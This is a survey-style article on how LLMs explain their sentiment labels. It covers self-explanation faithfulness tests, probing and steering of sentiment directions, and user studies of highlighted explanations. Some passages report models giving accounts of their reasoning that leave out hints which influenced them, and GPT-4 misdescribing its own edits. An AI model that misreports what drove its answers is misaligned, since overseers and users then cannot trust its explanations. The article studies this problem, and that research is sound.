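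But the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. If they pick out different words and still get similar marks, the test may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues found that the confidence figure they used hardly changed when they removed words, which supports this concern. They relied on a figure that ChatGPT wrote out because they couldn't see its probabilities. ChatGPT was 0.90 confident that "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" was positive, and still 0.80 confident when little remained except "One of the, movies". When ChatGPT gave its scores first, removing a single word made no difference for 83% of words.

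One of ChatGPT's explanations also contradicts its label. A reviewer wrote that it is "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT scored "good" at +0.8, "sign" at +0.6, "never" at −0.5 and "coma" at −0.7. With the other words, the scores add up to +2.3, a clearly positive total, but ChatGPT then labelled the sentence negative with a confidence of 0.7. The label was right, presumably because "never a good sign" means something that its words don't mean separately. ChatGPT seems to have scored the words as a word list would and based its label on something else.

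Other details suggest that ChatGPT was imitating what an explanation looks like. The sentences had 18 words on average, but when ChatGPT gave scores first, it used fewer than three different values per sentence, typically round ones such as 0.5. When the researchers showed it examples with finer scores, it copied some of those scores. In one test, it gave "great" a score of 0.825, the same as in an example.

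Asking for an explanation may also change the label. ChatGPT got 92% of the sentences right when it only had to label them, 88% when it had to explain the label afterwards, and 85% when it had to score the words first. With 100 sentences, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues still treat the same model with a different prompt as a different model, because the prompt influences everything the model generates. *From Plausible to Actionable* mentions the same problem. A manager who adds explanations to a system that used to give only labels should therefore measure its accuracy again.

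### Reasons written after the label

When a model explains a label it has already given, the label is part of the text it has to continue. Suppose a program picks the label for the monsoon sentence at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the label is "positive", the model may write that the traveller is looking forward to the trip, and if it is "negative", that the traveller is being ironic. Either explanation would sound sensible, but neither would mention that the program picked the label by chance.

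A reason that a model writes after choosing a label can still be accurate. The model can draw on its earlier activations for the sentence, which may contain traces of what favoured the label. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, suggest that a model with no knowledge of itself could also give accurate reasons if it imitates people well enough both when it labels texts and when it explains labels, because its explanations would then match its labelling.

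Madsen and colleagues tested several open-weight models' explanations of their sentiment labels for film reviews. A model labelled a review in one chat, edited it to reverse its sentiment in a second, and labelled the edited version in a third. The edit passed the test if the label changed. The third chat had to be new because the model might otherwise change its label only because it had been asked to reverse the sentiment. For another kind of explanation, the model listed the words needed to determine the sentiment, and a program blanked them out. The list passed if the model could no longer give a label. In a variant, the model blanked out the words itself.

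Edited reviews were the most faithful kind of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B, and blanked-out reviews for Falcon 40B. These models date from 2023, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but the test's limits also apply to newer models.

One reviewer called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful". Told to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, Llama 2 wrote a completely new one that praised a thrilling adventure. The label changed and the explanation passed the test, but the rewrite doesn't show which words in the original had mattered. With a different prompt, Llama 2 replaced "awful" with "fantastic", which is more informative, though it also needlessly swapped Australia and America.

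Madsen and colleagues also left out every review that a model labelled wrongly, because a wrong label makes the test hard to interpret. Their results therefore apply only to explanations of correct labels, but a manager most needs to understand the wrong ones.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because they compare its outputs with one another. A model can be consistent even if its explanation doesn't describe what happened inside it. Still, an explanation that fails the test is wrong about the model's behaviour, and a company can find that out without access to the model's internals.

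*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with three small models. The models' lists of key words agreed well with human judgement but did not always fully describe the models' decisions. Their edited texts could be both faithful and close to the original, but someone had to check each one.

### Edits that change too much or too little

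*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* examines whether an edit changes the model's answer and whether it is the smallest edit that would. A film review can be rewritten in endless ways, so nobody can find the smallest edit to one. The researchers therefore used simple tables. In one task, a model predicted from age and education whether somebody earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could get the model's answer to every one and see exactly where it changed.

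The seven models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the researchers asked for any edit that would change the answer, the models succeeded 97% of the time on the income task. But the edits were often far too large. When asked for an edit that would lead it to predict a high house price, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases, though a few more square feet might have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, success on the income task fell to 36%, because most edits were too small to change the answer.

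A sentiment system could fail in both ways. If asked what would have made the monsoon sentence positive, it might rewrite the whole sentence. If asked for the smallest change, it might replace "great" with "good" and wrongly predict that the label would change. The study didn't test sentiment, and its models are from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers suggest that training does little to encourage models to learn to predict their own answers. In its written reasoning, one DeepSeek model treated the task as if it were about another model that it couldn't test. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. An easier remedy for someone using a sentiment system is to have a program send the edited message to the model in a new chat and discard the explanation if the label stays the same.

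### Why imperfect explanations can still be informative

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for self-explanations so far. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. Five LLMs, some among the 18, predicted each model's answers to similar questions with and without access to its explanations.

Explanations from every one of the 18 models improved the predictions on average. The improvement was between 11% and 37% of the largest possible, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. If explanations contain some self-knowledge, the model's own should help more, and they did:

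| Models explained | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The model's own explanations had a consistent advantage over those written by a different model, which is evidence against the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations probably involve no real introspection. But the advantage was small. About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so readers were helped mostly by seeing a sensible reason for the answer, which any capable model could have supplied. Another model's explanation works well as long as the original model had a sensible reason for its answer. If the word "monsoon" alone produced the label, an explanation from another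 model that cited irony would mislead the reader, and only the small part of the benefit that comes from self-knowledge could help.

In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation, though some of them might have been wrong without it. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it steered into the men. The principle had sounded reasonable but did not explain why the two answers differed.

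The gain also ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on a diabetes task. Sentiment wasn't among the topics, so the gain for it is unknown. In a preliminary test, explanations helped more when the model reported higher confidence. If that holds for sentiment, explanations will be least informative for the ambiguous messages that people most want explained.

### Reasoning written before the label

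Reasoning that comes before the label can influence it, but it can still mislead. For example, the model may have favoured a label from the start and reach it whatever the reasoning contains. Researchers can test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Madsen and colleagues describe an experiment that put a false sum such as "2 + 3 = 6" into a model's reasoning. They note that the model may treat the error as a typo and ignore it, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret.

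The model's reasoning may also support its label but leave out what led the model to choose it. For example, if an employee adds "I think this customer is happy" to the prompt, that remark may lead the model to label the monsoon sentence positive. Its reasoning may cite only green hills and low prices, which support the label, without mentioning the remark.

Researchers look for such omissions by putting a hint at a particular answer into the prompt and checking whether the model acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 98% of its reasoning texts and 5% of its final answers. A tool that shows only the final answer would therefore hide an influence that the model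 had acknowledged in its reasoning. Models from all the companies tested also acknowledged hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

The measured rate of faithful reasoning depends on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method put the overall rate at 70% and another at 83%, and they differed most on hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Mayne and colleagues also object that the test works only on models that are swayed by the hints, and newer models are swayed less and less often. A model that ignores every hint could still misdescribe why it labelled an ordinary message.

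### Explanations of WhatsApp messages

*Reasoning Beyond Labels* is one of the few studies to examine labels, highlights and written reasons together on nuanced input. Its 6,197 WhatsApp messages mix English, Swahili and Sheng, a slang that young people in Nairobi use. "Sawa tu", for example, literally means "just okay" but can express resignation. Highlighting those two words would show a reader where the feeling is without identifying it as resignation.

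The prompt asked each of the seven models for key words, an explanation, a label and a confidence score from 0 to 5. Its template put the key words and explanation before the label, so they could have influenced it. The study didn't test whether they did, for example by removing the key words to see whether the label changed. Two people and GPT-4 rated the written explanations, but nobody rated the key words separately. GPT-4 gave the explanations higher ratings than the people did.

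The paper reports that several open-weight models scored much lower on the messages with reversed sentiment. The score, where 1 is perfect, multiplies the quality of the labels by the share of messages labelled, so a model can score badly by leaving messages unlabelled even if it reads the rest correctly. Google's Gemma-3-27B fell from 0.94 to 0.47 because it labelled only 48% of the reversed messages. The labels it did give scored 0.98, better than on the originals. Labelling only half the messages is still poor performance, but two other models labelled almost exactly the same share, which could point to a shared technical problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 did get worse at judging sentiment, since it labelled nearly all the reversed messages and its score still fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

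GPT-4 also wrote the study's reversed messages and explained each change, so readers can compare its explanations with the actual edits. It turned "Hahaha" into "This is not funny at all" and said it had replaced the words "emoji why?", which were not in the message. When it made nearly the same change in other cases, it only sometimes listed negation among the things it had altered. Since GPT-4 could misdescribe a visible edit, its account of a process inside the network deserves at least as much doubt.

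The reversed messages could be used to test the highlights better. One changes "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") to "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea"). Only the first word differs, so if a model's label changes, that word must have caused the change. A faithful highlight of the original would therefore include "Napenda".

### Models that explain another model's highlights

People find long lists of word scores hard to read, so some researchers have asked LLMs to turn them into prose. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu applied LIME and SHAP to a small sentiment classifier that labelled 89% of film reviews correctly. They scored the words in eight of the reviews, four of which it had labelled wrongly, and gave the scores to ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA with five prompts. They judged the explanations by reading them, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

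When the classifier was right, the summaries were generally good. When it was wrong, the LLMs sometimes detected the error and added comments. Claude went further and emphasised the words that supported the correct label, as if the classifier had chosen it. When the researchers told Claude which label the classifier had chosen, it changed the stated label but left most of the explanation as it was. A manager who read such a summary would see good reasons for a label the classifier hadn't given, or reasons that didn't fit the label it had given.

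The LLMs also added information that wasn't in the data. A method called Anchors returns a list of words that are enough to keep the label the same, without showing whether each word's effect is positive or negative. The list often included "not", which could have come from "not bad" or from "would not watch again". The LLMs assigned such words a positive or negative effect anyway. They also made mistakes when they added up scores for phrases. ChatGPT named one phrase as the most influential and then mentioned another with about twice the effect. Under most of the prompts, the models had to leave out the numbers, so an ordinary reader couldn't have caught the mistake.

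A stricter prompt, which told the LLMs to stick to the scores and not comment on the review, reduced the additions but didn't eliminate them. It also suppressed some useful comments. For example, the classifier tended to label very short negative reviews as positive, including "Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent." The word "decent" got a higher score than all the negative phrases together, and LLMs that were allowed to comment pointed out that this was strange. A tool could show the scores first and the LLM's opinion of them separately, so that readers can tell which part describes the classifier.

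## How sentiment is represented inside the model

The most direct evidence of how a model reached a sentiment judgement is in its activations, the numbers it computes between the text and the label. A person can rarely interpret a single activation, because a model can spread one piece of information over hundreds of them. Researchers therefore look for a sentiment direction, a line through the space of activations along which positive and negative texts separate.

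### From activations to a score

At each position in each layer, the activations form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every number. The simplest way to find a sentiment direction is to run the model on texts of known sentiment, average the activations for the positive ones, and subtract the average for the negative ones:

d = (1/|P|) × Σ a(p) − (1/|N|) × Σ a(n)

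P is the set of positive texts, N is the set of negative texts, and a(p) and a(n) are their activations at a chosen position and layer. The result, *d*, is an arrow from the middle of the negative texts to the middle of the positive ones. Projecting a new text's activations, *a*, onto this arrow gives a score:

score = (a · d) / ‖d‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ‖d‖ is the length of the arrow. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 6) for positive texts and (2, 2) for negative ones. Then *d* is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A text with activations (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / 5 = 4.8. The positive average scores 7.8 and the negative average 2.8, so this text falls slightly on the negative side of their midpoint, 5.3.

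Reading information from a model's activations is called probing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Activations also contain traces of a text's length, spelling and topic, many of which probably have no effect on the sentiment label.

To find out what information the model uses, researchers have to change its activations while it runs and see whether its answer changes. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those from another text. In ablation, they remove information, for example by setting the score along a direction to zero or to its average. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations.

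### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used probes and interventions to study GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They started with artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and looked for a direction representing sentiment in the activations at the adjective.

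Researchers tried five methods of finding a direction in the model's activations that represents sentiment. The first took the difference between the average activations for positive and negative texts. Two others used no labels: one split the activations into two clusters and took the line joining their centres, and the other took the line along which the activations varied most. The fourth trained a simple classifier and used its weights as the direction. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), looked for the direction along which swapping values between texts changed the model's answer the most.

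In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions were very similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.73 and 0.99. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 to any of them. The directions also worked on ordinary web text. For the words with the most extreme scores, the positive or negative label given by the direction matched GPT-4's label in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. Tigges and colleagues made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels.

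For a harder test, they turned to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the film reviews that GPT-4o later labelled for Messerschmidt and colleagues. They paired positive and negative phrases of equal length and gave one phrase's sentiment score to the other in a single layer of a Pythia model. Everything else stayed the same. The table shows how often this reversed the model's answer, using the best layer for each method:

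| Method of finding the direction | Artificial reviews | Real review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference between averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Trained classifier | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Line of greatest variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The sentiment direction clearly affects the answer, since a random direction has almost no effect. But even the best direction left the answer unchanged for nearly half of the real phrases, so the model must also have used information outside that direction. The simple difference between averages, which separates positive and negative words well, reversed only about one answer in six. DAS may have done better partly because it is trained to change the answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that it can fit a dataset too closely and push activations outside their normal range.

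### Sentiment stored at commas

The best-known result comes from an ablation experiment by Tigges and colleagues. They used reviews that contained at least one comma and that a larger Pythia model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the sentiment direction at every word and in every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy (38 of 50 points). Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

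Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss, even though commas have no sentiment of their own. Replacing each comma's activations entirely with those of an average comma lowered accuracy only slightly more, by 19 points, which suggests that most of the information the commas contributed was about sentiment.

The model seems to store a summary of the preceding text at commas and use it later. Tigges and colleagues also tested the model on short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. Changing the activations at the commas affected the prediction about as much as changing those at the words before them (37% and 38%). In a version with full stops, the summaries mattered more as the researchers inserted irrelevant text after each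 preference. With 22 extra tokens, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases they ended.

Word highlights can miss punctuation that the model uses to summarise sentiment. In "A slow start, but the ending is wonderful", the model may store its summary at the comma. A program that deletes the comma may still find that the score barely changes, because the model can store the summary at the next word instead. The highlights will then fall on "slow" and "wonderful", which is a reasonable account of where the sentiment came from but leaves out the position where the model may have combined the words.

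A method that scores positions inside the network could highlight the comma. This would be faithful, but most readers would see it as a fault. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, highlighted punctuation was a sign that the system was wrong, but here it could be part of a true explanation of a correct label.

### What the negation test leaves open

Tigges and colleagues also examined 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". They compared the sentiment score at the negated word in the first and tenth layers of the smallest GPT-2. The scores for "fail" and "doubt" went from negative to positive. The score changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how the researchers found the sentiment direction. They also found individual neurons that responded to particular patterns, including one for "hesitate" after a negation and one for "but" after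 "not bad".

The model evidently does more than look up each word in a list. But 27 examples is a small sample, and the researchers only read the scores, so the test doesn't show that the reversal affected an answer.

Irony is also harder than negation in two ways. First, no word in the monsoon sentence marks the reversal as "don't" does. Second, "don't" comes before "doubt", so attention can use it to change the score at "doubt", but "monsoon" comes after "great", and in most models a later word can't change the activations at an earlier one. Anyone who looked for the irony at "great" would therefore find plain praise, even in a model that recognised the irony.

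The review tests are more seriously limited because Tigges and colleagues kept only examples that the model had classified correctly. They did so because it is difficult to measure damage to an ability the model lacks. The results therefore partly explain how a model reads reviews correctly, but provide little evidence about how it misreads them.

### Two ways to miss the irony

If a model labels the monsoon sentence positive, it may have failed to detect the irony, or it may have detected it and still given the wrong label. The label alone doesn't show which happened, but a clearer prompt is more likely to help in the second case.

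To separate the two, a researcher could read the sentiment score at the end of the sentence. A low score wouldn't be enough, because "monsoon" might lower it in any sentence. The researcher would also need the dry-season version and a pair of plain statements, "The trip to Thailand is in the monsoon season" and "The trip to Thailand is in the dry season". With invented scores, there are three possibilities:

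| What happens inside the model | Plain, dry | Plain, monsoon | "Great idea", dry | "Great idea", monsoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The season has no effect | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| "Monsoon" always lowers the score | 0 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| The rain reverses the praise | 0 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

The useful measurement is again the interaction between the praise and the monsoon, but in the internal scores. In the second row, the monsoon lowers both sentences by 0.5, so the interaction is zero. In the third row, it lowers the plain statement by 0.5 and the praise by 1.4, so the interaction is −0.9. If the model's internal scores look like the third row and its label is still "positive", the model represented the clash internally but its answer didn't reflect it.

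An interaction of zero is harder to interpret, because the model could have failed to detect the irony or could represent it along some other direction. The researcher would also have to repeat the measurement on many ironic sentences, in case the model had memorized one of them as a stock joke.

### Tests on sarcasm and rhetorical questions

The closest published test comes from robotics. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) read a positive-to-negative score directly from a language model's last layer so that a robot's face could change expression as the model wrote each word. To check that the score depended on context, they built 200 sets of three short texts from a sarcasm dataset. In each set, one text had sarcastic positive words after a bad situation, one had the same words after a good situation, and one had openly negative words after the bad situation.

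In a small Qwen model, the sarcastic texts scored 0.19 lower than the sincere ones on a scale from −1 to 1, although the quoted words were identical. At the main positive word, such as "well", the difference was 0.22. The scores could differ at that word because the situation came before it, unlike in the monsoon sentence. A somewhat larger Llama model gave similar results.

The score isn't a fixed property of each word, but the test can't distinguish between the second and third rows of the table above. No text combined a bad situation with sincere praise, such as a flooded kitchen followed by "You're wonderful" to the neighbour who came to clean it up. If the score fell just as much in such a text, the bad situation alone would explain the result. Liu and colleagues also report that the sarcastic and openly negative texts had nearly the same scores, with 81.5% of pairs less than 0.15 apart.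 But that margin is large compared with an effect of 0.19, and both texts in each pair described the same bad situation.

There may also be no single direction for irony. Pang and colleagues' example of a damning sentence without a negative word, "How could anyone sit through this movie?", is a rhetorical question. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looked for such questions in the activations of two much larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers found one set of directions from Twitter questions and another from Reddit questions, and tested each set on the other site's questions.

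The directions still separated rhetorical questions from sincere ones fairly well. Their AUROC, the chance that a random rhetorical question scores higher than a random sincere one, was about 70% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. But directions from the two sites ranked different questions highest. Of all the questions on either direction's top list, often fewer than 20% were on both. Two random lists would share about 11% if each held a fifth of the questions. Some directions responded to a sceptical stance built up over a long argument, and others to the form of a short question.

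A direction can therefore work well on a new dataset even though it represents something different from the direction that works best there. So a direction found from sarcastic tweets could miss the irony in the monsoon sentence even if the model had represented it. A researcher would do better to try several directions before concluding that the model hadn't represented the irony.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared people and LLMs on sarcasm, idioms and slang, using their ratings of 240 sentences. GPT-4 matched people most closely, and three Gemma models of different sizes matched them about equally well. The "representations" in this study are patterns in those ratings, so the results describe the models' answers, not their activations.

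### Emotions in a commercial model

Most of this work uses small open-weight models, but AI companies can also examine the activations of their own commercial models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

Researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text. The 171 resulting directions varied most along a line running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Positions on this line had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The line accounted for 26% of the variation among the directions, so a single positive-to-negative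 score leaves out most of what distinguishes the emotions.

One of their tests, like the monsoon sentence, requires knowledge from outside the text. A user writes that they feel really great because they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and their pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which can be fatal. Only one digit differs, so the words are equally cheerful in both versions. The emotion scores showed no clear difference in early layers, but in late layers the score for "terrified" was higher with the dangerous dose. The model's knowledge about doses had changed the emotional reading.

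However, the user in this example is sincere and isn't terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score as an assessment of the situation, not of what the user feels. A researcher would be wrong to read it as a measure of the writer's feelings, which are what a sentiment system is supposed to judge.

The emotion scores also depend on where in the text they are read. Scores at the colon just before the model's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply that followed, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The scores at the colon appear to reflect the tone of what the model is about to write. When the user was angry and the model was preparing a calm answer, the scores at the two positions differed. Someone diagnosing a misreading should therefore read the score at the end of the customer's message as well as just before the label.

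Sofroniew and colleagues also report a probe that failed to generalise. They trained it to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On new conversations of the same kinds, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial conversations, which testing only on similar conversations would not have revealed.

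Steering experiments show that some of these directions affect what the model does. The model chose between pairs of activities, and its choices were used to calculate a preference rating for each activity, from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "hostile" direction while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average, and adding "blissful" raised it by 212. These results concern the model's own choices and don't show whether the same directions affect its judgement of a customer's message.

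Other studies have found similar structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 between the main axis of variation and pleasantness in two open-weight models. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that steering produced the intended emotion in a model's writing in 91% of tests. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering changed the behaviour of even very small models, but it also made some of them produce Chinese words or emojis, which suggests that steering can affect more than the intended emotion.

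The depth at which a model registers a feeling seems to depend on how the text expresses it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, patched activations from messages about good or bad news into a neutral version in three small models. In one example, the writer had been accepted into a PhD programme, had been rejected from it or, in the neutral version, had just received an email about it. Patching in activations from bad news had the largest effect about 14% to 27% of the way through the network, while those from good news had the largest effect at 53% to 66%.

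Venkatesh suggests that early layers can detect words like "rejected" because they are so distinctive. That would fit the Tylenol result, where no single word indicates danger and the difference appears in the late layers. But the "negative" replies in this experiment were mostly flat words such as "okay" and "noted", so the experiment measured a lack of congratulations more than sympathy or sadness. The late layers seem a better place to look for the irony in the monsoon sentence, since it depends on context.

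### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

A model can hold two readings of a phrase at once. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh et al., 2025) examines 245 idioms such as "kick the bucket", mostly in a small Llama model. Disabling parts of the first few layers made the model less likely to continue the sentence as if somebody had died and more likely to continue as if somebody had kicked a container. From the word after the idiom, one route through the network favoured the figurative meaning, while a more direct route carried the literal one to the output.

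Irony may work differently from idioms, since a model can memorise an idiom but has to work out what an ironic remark means. If the two work similarly, finding the ironic reading in the activations wouldn't show that the model took the remark literally by accident, because both readings might be present in every case, including those the model gets right.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between the information in a model's activations and its answers about medical cases. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, read 400 patient cases and recognised only 65 of the 144 dangerous ones (45%). A probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers conclude that the model had nearly perfect knowledge that it failed to use.

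The probe may have had an easier task than the model. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. Based on these counts, a probe that recognised only who wrote the text would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe reached 95% even in an early layer, which is consistent with style having helped it. A sentiment study would have the same problem if its ironic texts came from Twitter and its sincere ones from product reviews.

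Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by intervening. Strong steering worked best, correcting 19 of the 79 missed dangers but making 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with danger, but setting the top 20 to the values they had in correctly recognised cases changed no answers. So even a correct diagnosis of the monsoon sentence might not lead directly to a fix.

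Steering is also weak evidence of how a model normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined an internal feature of Google's Gemma 2 that is active when a question concerns an unfamiliar person or film. Pushing the feature far beyond its usual values made the model decline to answer much more often. Setting it to a value it has for real unfamiliar names barely increased refusals. The extreme push probably affected the model's answers through routes in the network that ordinary questions don't use.

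One proposed way to test a sentiment direction is to use values that occur naturally, as the patching experiments of Tigges and colleagues did. Suppose a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.05 for a sincere sentence and, correctly, 0.85 for its ironic counterpart. A researcher copies the ironic sentence's sentiment score, its value along the direction, into the sincere sentence. The probability rises to 0.45, which reproduces (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or half, of the natural difference. Copying the sincere score into the ironic sentence lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.65, which removes only a quarter of the difference. The direction can produce much of the effect, but the model also has other ways to reach the label.

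Copying in a direction's value can have a stronger or weaker effect than removing it. Che and Li found directions for familiar and unfamiliar names in two models. In Llama, copying the value in had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma the reverse was true.

This test has to start with ironic sentences that the model labels correctly, to establish that its labels depend on the direction. A misread sentence can't establish this, because if the model labels both the monsoon sentence and its dry-season version positive with similar confidence, there is no difference to reproduce or remove. Once the dependence is established, the researcher can check the monsoon sentence's score. If it falls as far as it does for the correctly labelled sentences and the label is still positive, the model represented the irony and the error arose between that point and the answer. None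 of these studies carried out both steps to examine misread irony.

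## Whether explanations help people catch misreadings

Most people who use a sentiment system see a label, perhaps with highlighted words or a written reason, but not the model's activations. They then decide whether to accept the label. An explanation helps if it leads them to accept more correct labels or reject more misreadings, as long as they don't get worse at the other task by as much. Liking the explanation or trusting the system more doesn't show that the explanation helped.

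Suppose a model labels 100 messages and gets 80 right. Three groups of people check the labels, with these invented results:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 68 | 68 |
| Misreadings accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| All labels accepted | 72 | 80 | 72 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 | 84 |

A decision is correct if the person accepts a right label or rejects a misreading. The persuasive explanation leads people to accept four more right labels but also four more misreadings, so they still make 24 mistakes. The new mistakes are probably worse for the travel company, because accepting a misreading can leave an angry customer without a call. The informative explanation leaves the number of accepted labels at 72, so a company that only counted accepted labels would think the explanation had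 no effect.

Someone who accepted all 100 labels without reading the messages would make 80 correct decisions, more than either of the groups that made 76. Researchers therefore also have to compare people's accuracy with the model's own accuracy.

### Highlights on beer and book reviews

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares the accuracy of people alone, people helped by a model that explained its answers, and the model alone in earlier experiments. In one experiment, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. They got 51% right alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone got 87% right. In every experiment listed, people would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers.

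Bansal and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the AI was a small transformer fine-tuned on the same kind of text. The researchers chose reviews so that its accuracy was 84%, close to the 85% to 87% that people had scored in trials. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer and a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI. They found out after each review whether they had been right.

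One group worked without the AI, and another saw its label and confidence. Other groups also saw highlights calculated by LIME, which marked either the words that supported the AI's label or the words for both labels in two colours. In an "adaptive" version, the highlights for the other label appeared only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. Another group saw the adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. Each group had about 100 people.

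On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% with the AI's label and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that label. None of the highlights, including the phrases the researcher had picked, made people significantly more accurate than the label and confidence did. The result was the same for the book reviews and the logic questions.

These averages combine two opposite effects. When the AI was right, explanations of its answer made people more likely to be right. When it was wrong, they made people more likely to be wrong on the beer reviews and the logic questions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations increase acceptance whether or not the AI is correct. The book reviews were an exception, as highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot most of the AI's errors on books themselves, which the researchers think may have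 taught them to rely on it less. However, each set of reviews contained only eight wrong labels, so a few unusual reviews could also account for the difference between beer and books.

Participants' comments suggest why the highlights helped so little. Of those who mentioned using them, about three in ten had used them to read faster, and only 17% to check the AI. A hurried reader may miss a review's negative last sentence if the highlights cover its positive first one. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with the hand-picked highlights, compared with 57% when it showed only a label and confidence, although these highlights didn't make participants more accurate.

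The researchers left out ambiguous reviews because they couldn't have scored the answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about irony, where a manager needs the most help.

### Learning what a model will get wrong

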